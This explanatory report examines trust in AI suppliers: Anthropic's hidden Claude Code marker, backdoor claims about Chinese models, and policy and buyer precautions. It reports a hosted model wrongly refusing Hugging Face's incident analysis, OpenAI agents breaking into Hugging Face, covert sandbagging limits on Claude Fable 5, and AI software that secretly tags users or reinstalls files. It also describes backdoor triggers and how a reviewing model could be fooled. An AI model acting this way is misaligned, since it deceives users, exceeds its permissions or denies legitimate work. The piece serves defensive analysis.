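Anthropic says the marker was an experiment to catch unauthorised resellers and prevent distillation. This explanation fits the timing and the contents of the two lists, which name AI developers and resellers. On 23 February, several weeks before the release, Anthropic had accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude (reported in Bloomberg's *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains*). Belanger cites a Washington Post investigation that found resellers offering subscriptions worth $100 a month for as little as $12. The code was already ten weeks old when the US issued its export order on 12 June, so the order can't have prompted the marker, although Malwarebytes suggested it might have.

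Anthropic answered the Chinese warning by saying that users in China were never allowed to use Claude Code. That explains why it wanted to find them, but not why it hid the check from everyone, including customers elsewhere who had set up a custom address for legitimate reasons. For a company gateway in Ohio, Claude Code would normally have left the apostrophe unchanged, but it still examined the gateway's address without telling the company.

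A reasonable argument for keeping the marker secret is that resellers could easily have removed it if they had known about it. Thereallo replies that any serious opponent could defeat it anyway by changing the address or the time zone, so it mostly caught ordinary developers with unusual setups. This is probably true of a well-funded AI laboratory, which could afford to take the program apart, but it is less convincing for small resellers and their customers, who had no particular reason to look. Schmalbach suggests a compromise with little downside for Anthropic, which could have told users that prompts may contain routing information without saying where.

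### Antiy's graded findings

The most detailed Chinese analysis is by the security company Antiy. *From Paper Preannouncement to Crossing the Line*, which Antiy published in an AI-translated English edition, grades the main claims by the strength of the evidence:

| Claim | Antiy's grade |
|---|---|
| The mechanism raises problems of transparency and trust | Strong |
| Claude Code detected Chinese connections and hid the result in the prompt | Moderate to high |
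| Anthropic's servers used the marks to block users or change how the model behaved | Inference |
| The mechanism was spyware or stole code | Insufficient evidence |

Antiy therefore rejects the word "spyware" and prefers "backdoor risk", which it says agrees with the Chinese authorities' assessment. It says openly that it analyses the matter "from the perspective of China's national security interests", and it urges China to depend less on foreign AI. Its technical findings are still credible because they match those of Thereallo and Schmalbach, who worked from their own copies of the program.

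The rest of its argument is weaker. Antiy claims that Anthropic reused the logic of its own *Sleeper Agents* experiment, with time zones and domains as triggers in place of the year 2024. *Sleeper Agents* measured a large change in the code that the model wrote. Claude Code changed the text sent to the model, but nobody has shown that this changed Claude's answers. In its own appendix, Antiy rates the product evidence for the comparison as low. It also dates the Reddit post to March, before the code existed in any version that Schmalbach examined.

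Antiy also discusses Claude Desktop, another Anthropic program. In April 2026 the security researcher Alexander Hanff found that its Mac version had added configuration files to seven web browsers without asking. These files let a browser extension start a program outside the browser with all the user's permissions, and Claude Desktop restored the files if the user deleted them. Antiy reproduced the behaviour, and Anthropic later added a switch that lets users give permission. The files gave the software a route to much more access than the marker did, but they affected users everywhere, and Antiy says nobody has proved that data was stolen.

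### Was it a backdoor, and did a state order it?

The marker certainly exists, because several people found it independently in the program, one of them in a copy with Anthropic's digital signature. Anthropic also certainly added it on purpose, since Shihipar said so and writing and encoding a list of 147 domains takes deliberate work. This evidence is stronger than the evidence for any of the suspected flaws in Chinese models.

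No public evidence shows that the US government ordered the marker. Antiy had strong reason to publish any order, document or witness account it had, but it cites only Anthropic's links with American intelligence agencies and the past cooperation of other American companies. Anthropic had sufficient commercial reasons of its own to use the marker. It was also in open conflict with the administration that spring over military uses of its models, which makes secret cooperation less likely but doesn't rule it out. A spokesperson told the Washington Post that Anthropic works with the government and other laboratories against distillation, but the company could have acted on that shared interest without an order.

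The marker also differed from a normal backdoor because it gave Anthropic information about users but no access to their machines. Penligent found no evidence that it could run commands, collect files or steal passwords. The marker would be closer to a backdoor if Anthropic had used it to give marked users worse answers without telling them. Whether Anthropic did so depends on what happened on its servers.

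### What happened on the server

Taking a program apart shows what it sends, but not what the recipient does with it. Schmalbach captured no live traffic, and he points out that a mark reached Anthropic only if the router forwarded the whole prompt. Some marks probably never reached Anthropic. For example, DeepSeek lets people use Claude Code with DeepSeek models, and those requests would have matched the keyword "deepseek" and gone to DeepSeek, which had no reason to pass them on.

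Anthropic could have used the marks it received to count resellers, close accounts, or send suspected copiers to a weaker model, as American agencies recommended in September. It had recently placed hidden limits on Claude Fable 5, which it withdrew in June after researchers and developers accused it of "secret sabotage", according to Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Nothing published connects those limits with the marker.

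Outsiders could test part of this, because anyone with access to Claude's API can write the date line themselves. A researcher could send the same programming tasks with each of the eight combinations and compare the answers. A difference would be important evidence that the model itself reacted to the mark. Finding no difference would mean much less, because Anthropic could have acted on the user's account rather than the model, or switched off a rule on its servers when it removed the marker in July. Only Anthropic's records could show whether the company stored the marks, how long it kept them, and whether it treated any customer differently because of them.

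## What buyers and governments do without proof

Governments and companies have to choose AI suppliers even though nobody can prove that a model is free of backdoors. Most look at who made the model, who could give its maker orders, and how much damage a hidden function could do.

### The House report of November 2026

The fullest public argument for restricting Chinese models is *Beijing's AI Playbook*, which the House's Homeland Security and China committees published on 20 November 2026. The committees spent seven months studying how Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere use Chinese open-weight models. Airbnb, for example, runs customised versions of Qwen on servers in the United States, where an assistant handles about 80,000 customer-support exchanges a day, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). The investigation did not establish that any of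 this use led to a cyberattack or a leak, as Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* reports.

The committees' fifth finding is that the risks grow as Chinese models become more capable, and that ordinary evaluations may miss differences in how the models behave. Bot Mutiny describes evidence for both claims. Its account covers roughly the first 20 of the report's 50 pages.

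To support the claim about evaluations, the committees cite findings like CrowdStrike's that some Chinese models write less secure code when a prompt mentions politically sensitive topics. A standard benchmark would miss this because it doesn't vary the customer's name or politics. However, CrowdStrike doubts that DeepSeek planted this behavior.

To support the claim about capability, they cite assessments of the newest open-weight model from Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, which can build complete hacking tools on its own. Removing its safeguards cut its refusal rate from about 95 percent to between 3 and 6 percent, for an estimated $4,400. This endangers people whom the model's users might attack, but it doesn't show whether the model has a function hidden from the company using it, so there is little public evidence of hidden behaviour.

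The committees make 12 recommendations. They would bar Chinese models from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure and, with a narrow procedure for exceptions, from federal systems and federal contract work. They also want a standard for recording where models come from, systematic testing of Chinese models, and an "AI bill of materials" listing the models and other components inside a product. Anysphere's case supports this last proposal well, because the public didn't learn that its flagship model was built on Kimi until an independent developer worked it out.

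The case for the bans relies heavily on the experience with Huawei and ZTE. After the 2012 warning, small carriers kept buying their equipment because it was cheap, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. This is a good argument for acting early when removal is expensive, but AI models can be much easier to replace than radios on cell towers, at least for a company that knows which models it runs. DoorDash told the committees that it could move most uses of its Chinese models to other models almost immediately, and that replacing one embedded in a larger system might take up to six months.

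Congress has enacted none of the recommendations. Democrats won both chambers in November (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*), so the two Republican chairmen behind the report will lose their posts in January. Ro Khanna, the China committee's top Democrat, wants the United States to compete on open models instead of retreating from them (Rogin and Frankel, *Washington is mobilizing to deal with the threat of Chinese AI*). The investigation has still had some effect. Anysphere told the committees that it would explore phasing out Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk" (Mint, *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*). Anysphere also has a commercial reason to switch, because its new owner, SpaceX, develops the rival Grok models.

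### Bans on government use

Several governments have restricted Chinese AI in their own offices. A Department of Homeland Security order that became public in October 2026 bars DeepSeek from the systems of federal civilian agencies. By June the Department of War and some other agencies had barred Chinese models more generally, according to Help Net Security. Taiwan, Australia and the Czech Republic restricted government use of DeepSeek in 2025.

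These three governments were mainly worried about the data that DeepSeek's services collect and China's power to demand it. That is a sound reason to keep officials off a hosted service even if the model has no backdoor, but a much weaker reason to ban weights that run on a ministry's own machines. The Czech cybersecurity agency made this distinction in its warning, which exempted open DeepSeek models that run locally without contacting the company's servers.

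In June 2024 the US Commerce Department also banned the Russian company Kaspersky's antivirus software for everyone, without showing that it contained a backdoor. According to Just Security, the department reasoned that Russian law compelled Kaspersky to cooperate with the intelligence services and that antivirus software has privileged access to its users' systems. The same reasoning would cover a Chinese coding agent that can read files and run commands. For a third country, it would also cover an American agent, since Section 702 compels American companies to help with intelligence collection.

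China restricts American AI more broadly. Its internet regulator must approve every generative AI service available to the public and has approved no leading American model, Help Net Security reports. Developers have to show that a model passes China's content controls, according to Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models*. The rule is therefore mostly about censorship and is little evidence of what Beijing believes about American backdoors. It also affects some American developers less, because companies such as Anthropic don't offer their services in China anyway.

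### Precautions a buyer can take

A company or a smaller country can limit what a hidden function could do, even though it can't order a foreign developer to open its records.

| Precaution | Hiding places it covers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Run the weights on its own machines | The supplier's servers and later changes to them | Backdoors in the weights; flaws in code the model writes |
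| Block outbound connections | Client software or agents that send data out | Damage on the machine itself; flaws in software used elsewhere |
| Check all generated code | Vulnerabilities planted in the buyer's own software | Flaws the reviewers miss; an agent's other actions |
| Use two suppliers | An off switch at one of them | A backdoor in either model |
| Fix versions | Malicious updates | Anything already in the fixed version |
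| Trace ancestry | Weights from an undisclosed base model | Whether the base model has a backdoor |

In Semafor's *Chinese open-weight models reignite AI safety debate*, the China specialist Samm Sacks argues that safety depends on "who owns and operates" the server a model runs on, not on who made the model. She is right about who can read the data, but a server's owner can't prevent the model from writing flawed code. Owning the server is also expensive. Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at half a byte each, they would fill 1.4 terabytes, so a buyer would need 18 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each just to hold them.

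Many buyers will therefore rent a model from a cloud company and have to trust that company instead. Moonshot may still be involved, because the licence for its Kimi K3 model requires larger companies that sell access to the model to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot. Just Security notes that customers might never see the terms of that agreement.

**Blocking connections.** The safest rule is to block every outside address except those on a short list. Coding agents often download free software libraries, so the buyer needs to keep copies of these on an internal server. The buyer should also block unnecessary lookups of website names. An agent can put stolen text into the name it looks up, and the request may reach an attacker's server even if the firewall blocks the website. In Cohere's test, the lack of a connection stopped Qwen's upload, which is some practical evidence that blocking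 works.

**Checking code.** A buyer should check code from every model, since American and Chinese models both write many accidental flaws. Automatic scanners can search for common mistakes while people concentrate on critical parts such as logins and payments. A second model can also review the code, but it should come from a different developer, because a backdoored model could be trained to approve its own flaws. If the first reviewer finds 80 of 100 flaws, a second who finds 80 percent of the remaining 20 leaves 4. A second reviewer who tends to miss the same flaws as the first, and so finds only half of the 20, leaves 10. A buyer can test its reviewers by adding known flaws to some code and counting how many they find.

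**Using more than one supplier.** The Singaporean bank OCBC built about 30 internal tools on Qwen, DeepSeek and Google's Gemma, and can switch models, according to Hindustan Times' *China’s Lead in Open-Source AI Jolts Washington and Silicon Valley*. This protects the bank if a supplier withdraws a model, but doesn't reduce the risk of a backdoor. If each of two models independently has a 1 percent chance of containing one, a buyer that divides its work between them has about a 2 percent chance of using at least one backdoored model. The buyer could greatly reduce the risk by accepting only answers on which both models agree. This is practical for sorting documents but harder for programming, because two models rarely write the same program.

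A buyer can stay on a fixed version of a model by keeping one copy of the weights and recording its hash, and can hold back updates to client software until specialists have examined them. A company that had stayed on version 2.1.90 of Claude Code would never have had Anthropic's hidden marker, but one that had stayed on version 2.1.91 would still have had it after Anthropic removed it. Old versions also lack later security fixes. A hosted supplier may offer a version of its model labelled with a date, but customers have to take its word that the model hasn't changed.

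**Tracing ancestry.** In March 2026 the Japanese company Rakuten launched the model Rakuten AI 3.0 with some government funding. Its configuration files, which describe how the network is arranged, showed that it was built on DeepSeek V3 (Homeland Security Newswire, *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*). In August the American network company Cisco warned that country-of-origin labels can hide the earlier models a product depends on and any behaviour and security risks it inherited from them (Townsend, 2026, *Think You’ve Eliminated Chinese AI?*). A company that has banned Chinese suppliers may therefore still be using Chinese weights under another label.

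An investigator with a model's weights can also compare them with those of known models to trace its ancestry, because light fine-tuning usually changes most of them only slightly. This wouldn't reveal that a developer had trained a new model on another model's answers, though most ordinary backdoors don't spread that way. Knowing a model's ancestry helps the buyer identify which warnings and test results apply, though it doesn't make the model safer by itself.

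### A ministry's choice

Suppose a finance ministry in a third country wants an AI agent to help write its tax software. It can use a hosted American model or run a Chinese open-weight model on its own servers.

The Chinese model is better for confidentiality. If the ministry blocks outside connections, the ministry's source code stays in the building. With the American model, the supplier would receive any code the agent worked on, and the US government could demand a copy. The ministry could prevent this only by keeping sensitive code away from the agent.

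The Chinese model also carries less risk of a sudden cut-off like the one Anthropic's foreign customers experienced in June 2026. But Beijing's proposed export licences could prevent the ministry from getting the next version.

Either model could have a backdoor that plants flaws in the ministry's software. If the ministry's name triggered the Chinese model's backdoor, the ministry could remove its name and country from prompts, file names and comments to make the backdoor less likely to activate. The tax rules might still identify the country, though. Removing these details would help much less with the American model, because its supplier knows the account belongs to the ministry.

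A ministry that sends huge numbers of automated requests to the hosted service might also be mistaken for a user trying to copy the model, and be given altered answers. The American agencies' September advice on altering answers to suspected copiers tells AI companies to watch for unusually heavy use, according to ExecutiveGov's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of China AI Distillation Campaigns*. Regular repeat tests could reveal altered answers, and Chinese AI companies already run quality checks for this purpose, according to NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026).

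The American model is probably better at resisting outside attackers. In a 2025 US government test, DeepSeek's most secure model was on average 12 times as likely as leading American models to follow malicious instructions, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025). Newer Chinese models have improved, but the ministry should still not let its agent read web pages or incoming emails.

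Code review may matter more than the choice of model. Suppose that two models would each write 100 serious flaws a year by accident, and that reviewers catch 90 percent of them. One model also has a backdoor that adds five well-disguised flaws, of which reviewers catch three. Software written with that model has 12 remaining flaws, two of them planted. Choosing the other model would remove two flaws, while raising the share of accidental flaws that reviewers catch to 95 percent would remove five. However, the supplier state knows where to look for the planted flaws, while any attacker has to search for the accidental ones. A ministry that particularly fears that state should give the planted flaws more weight.

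Under these assumptions, a ministry with skilled engineers should run the Chinese model on an isolated network, at least for confidential systems. The reviewing model should also run on the ministry's machines, since using a hosted one would send the code abroad. The reviewer could be an open-weight model from the American company Nvidia or the French company Mistral. A ministry without such engineers would probably do better with the American service, but should use it only for code whose disclosure would do little harm. The answer would be different for Taiwan, which has much more reason to fear a Chinese backdoor than an American demand for data.

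### Whether to ban, test or leave users to decide

Supporters of a ban don't think they need to prove that Beijing has planted anything. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, argues that widespread use of Chinese AI gives Beijing leverage and spreads security weaknesses "even when no one in Beijing lifts a finger". Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies says companies will ignore security to get a lower initial cost (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*).

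Opponents reply that a general ban would be hard to define or enforce. The Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea* asks how it would apply to a Chinese model on an American company's own servers, or to one improved by an American start-up and later hosted in Europe. A ban could also take away a useful tool. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, a hosted American model refused to help Hugging Face analyse the attack because its safeguards wrongly flagged the request as hacking. The company then used a Chinese model, GLM-5.2, on its own machines. These objections are weaker against a ban limited to sensitive government systems, where an agency can require its contractors to disclose which models they use.

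American officials have also considered indirect restrictions. *Washington confronts China’s open-source models* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that the government could label Chinese models a supply-chain risk, which would limit their use by government contractors. An executive order that officials discussed in 2025 would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches, according to The Week's *AI*. Nobody can honestly guarantee that a model has no backdoor, so the order would have come close to banning hosting.

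Others would test models before restricting them. The former State Department official who made this case in Just Security wants the government to publish its results, turn them into standards, and restrict models that fail. The official estimates that $60 million a year would pay for regular testing by CAISI. CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but the Commerce Department held back the results for months. *Regulate, Don't Ban* proposes the same safety tests for American and Chinese models, covering hacking, biological weapons and loss of human control. This is fairer to suppliers, but none of those tests checks for a backdoor.

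The main problem with any such scheme is that a model with a secret trigger could pass the tests, and buyers might then drop their other precautions. Supporters can reply that tests also find weaknesses that ordinary criminals exploit, and that a certificate can state what the testers checked. The former official considers labels for Chinese AI meaningless without public test results. This view undervalues labels, because a customer who doesn't know that a product contains Kimi can't look up Kimi's test results.

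In July 2026, 179 founders and companies signed a letter urging Washington not to cut off access to open-weight models. The signatories have a commercial interest in cheap models, but they are right that a ban would be expensive. In August, 60 percent of American token requests on OpenRouter went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese, and American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token, according to Uren. A firm that summarises restaurant reviews also doesn't need the same protection as a power company, which has more to lose.

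The person who chooses a model isn't always the one who bears the risk. Cursor's customers didn't choose Kimi, and a start-up's code may later reach a defence contractor. This is a good reason to make suppliers disclose what their products contain, even if the government leaves the choice of model to users.

Better American open-weight models would give users another option. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes letting AI companies cooperate on security without breaking competition law if they release capable open models on a regular schedule. A ministry in a third country could then inspect an American model and run it offline, as it can with a Chinese one. The ministry would still need to review the code, because American weights could also contain a backdoor.
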